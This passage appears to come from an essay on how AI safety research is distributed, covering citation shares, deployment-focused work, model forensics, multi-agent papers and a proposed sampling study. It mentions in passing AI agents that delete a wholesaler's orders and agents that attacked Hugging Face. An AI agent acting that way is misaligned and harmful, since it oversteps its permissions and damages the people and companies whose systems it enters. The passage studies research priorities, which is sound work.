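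Papers in the eight risk areas received about 4% of the citations to company research and 6% of those to university research, nearly the same as their share of papers. Other researchers evidently find this work about as useful as the rest. However, a few heavily cited papers distort the average. The equivalent of nine company papers on finance received a third of the companies' citations in these areas, and most of the finance papers aren't about safety.

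It is also unclear what share of safety research should concern deployed systems. Work on a training method that made models refuse to use other people's passwords would count as pre-deployment research, yet it would protect companies whose systems a deployed agent might enter. Some questions about deployment need only a few good studies, if researchers can get the data, while others may need hundreds. A fixed target, such as a quarter of all safety papers, would probably just encourage researchers to relabel their existing work as deployment research.

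A list of unanswered questions is a better guide for funders. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes several in model forensics, which uses traces such as hidden patterns in a model's output to identify the model that produced it. Researchers still need to work out how to make these tools compatible, how to use them without exposing users, and how a regulator could rely on them to decide who was responsible for a harm. Progress on any of these would help in cases like the wholesaler's, where the victim can't tell whose agent deleted its orders.

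The case that researchers have neglected interacting agents is fairly strong. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on the subject up to mid-2024, and the three conferences accepted 45 papers in about seven and a half years, while companies moved from chatbots to running thousands of agents. The number of papers is now growing quickly, but conference counts will lag behind because 25 of the 47 multi-agent papers in *Beyond Component Testing* were still preprints.

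The counts don't show how much safety research concerns AI systems that improve AI systems, because none of Strauss and colleagues' eight categories, Delaney and colleagues' eleven or the conference count's 17 is for automated AI research. A paper on whether people can still oversee such research might be counted under policy, evaluation or oversight. Most of the direct evidence so far has come from company reports and METR's visit to Anthropic, which no conference count would include.

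Researchers could get a more useful count inexpensively by reading a random sample of 300 recent safety papers and reports in full. They would record whether each study examined a system in use and whether its evidence came from logs, users or an audit. If the true share were 16%, the sample would put it within about four percentage points. The researchers would first have to agree whether internal deployment counts, because a definition limited to public release would exclude any study of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
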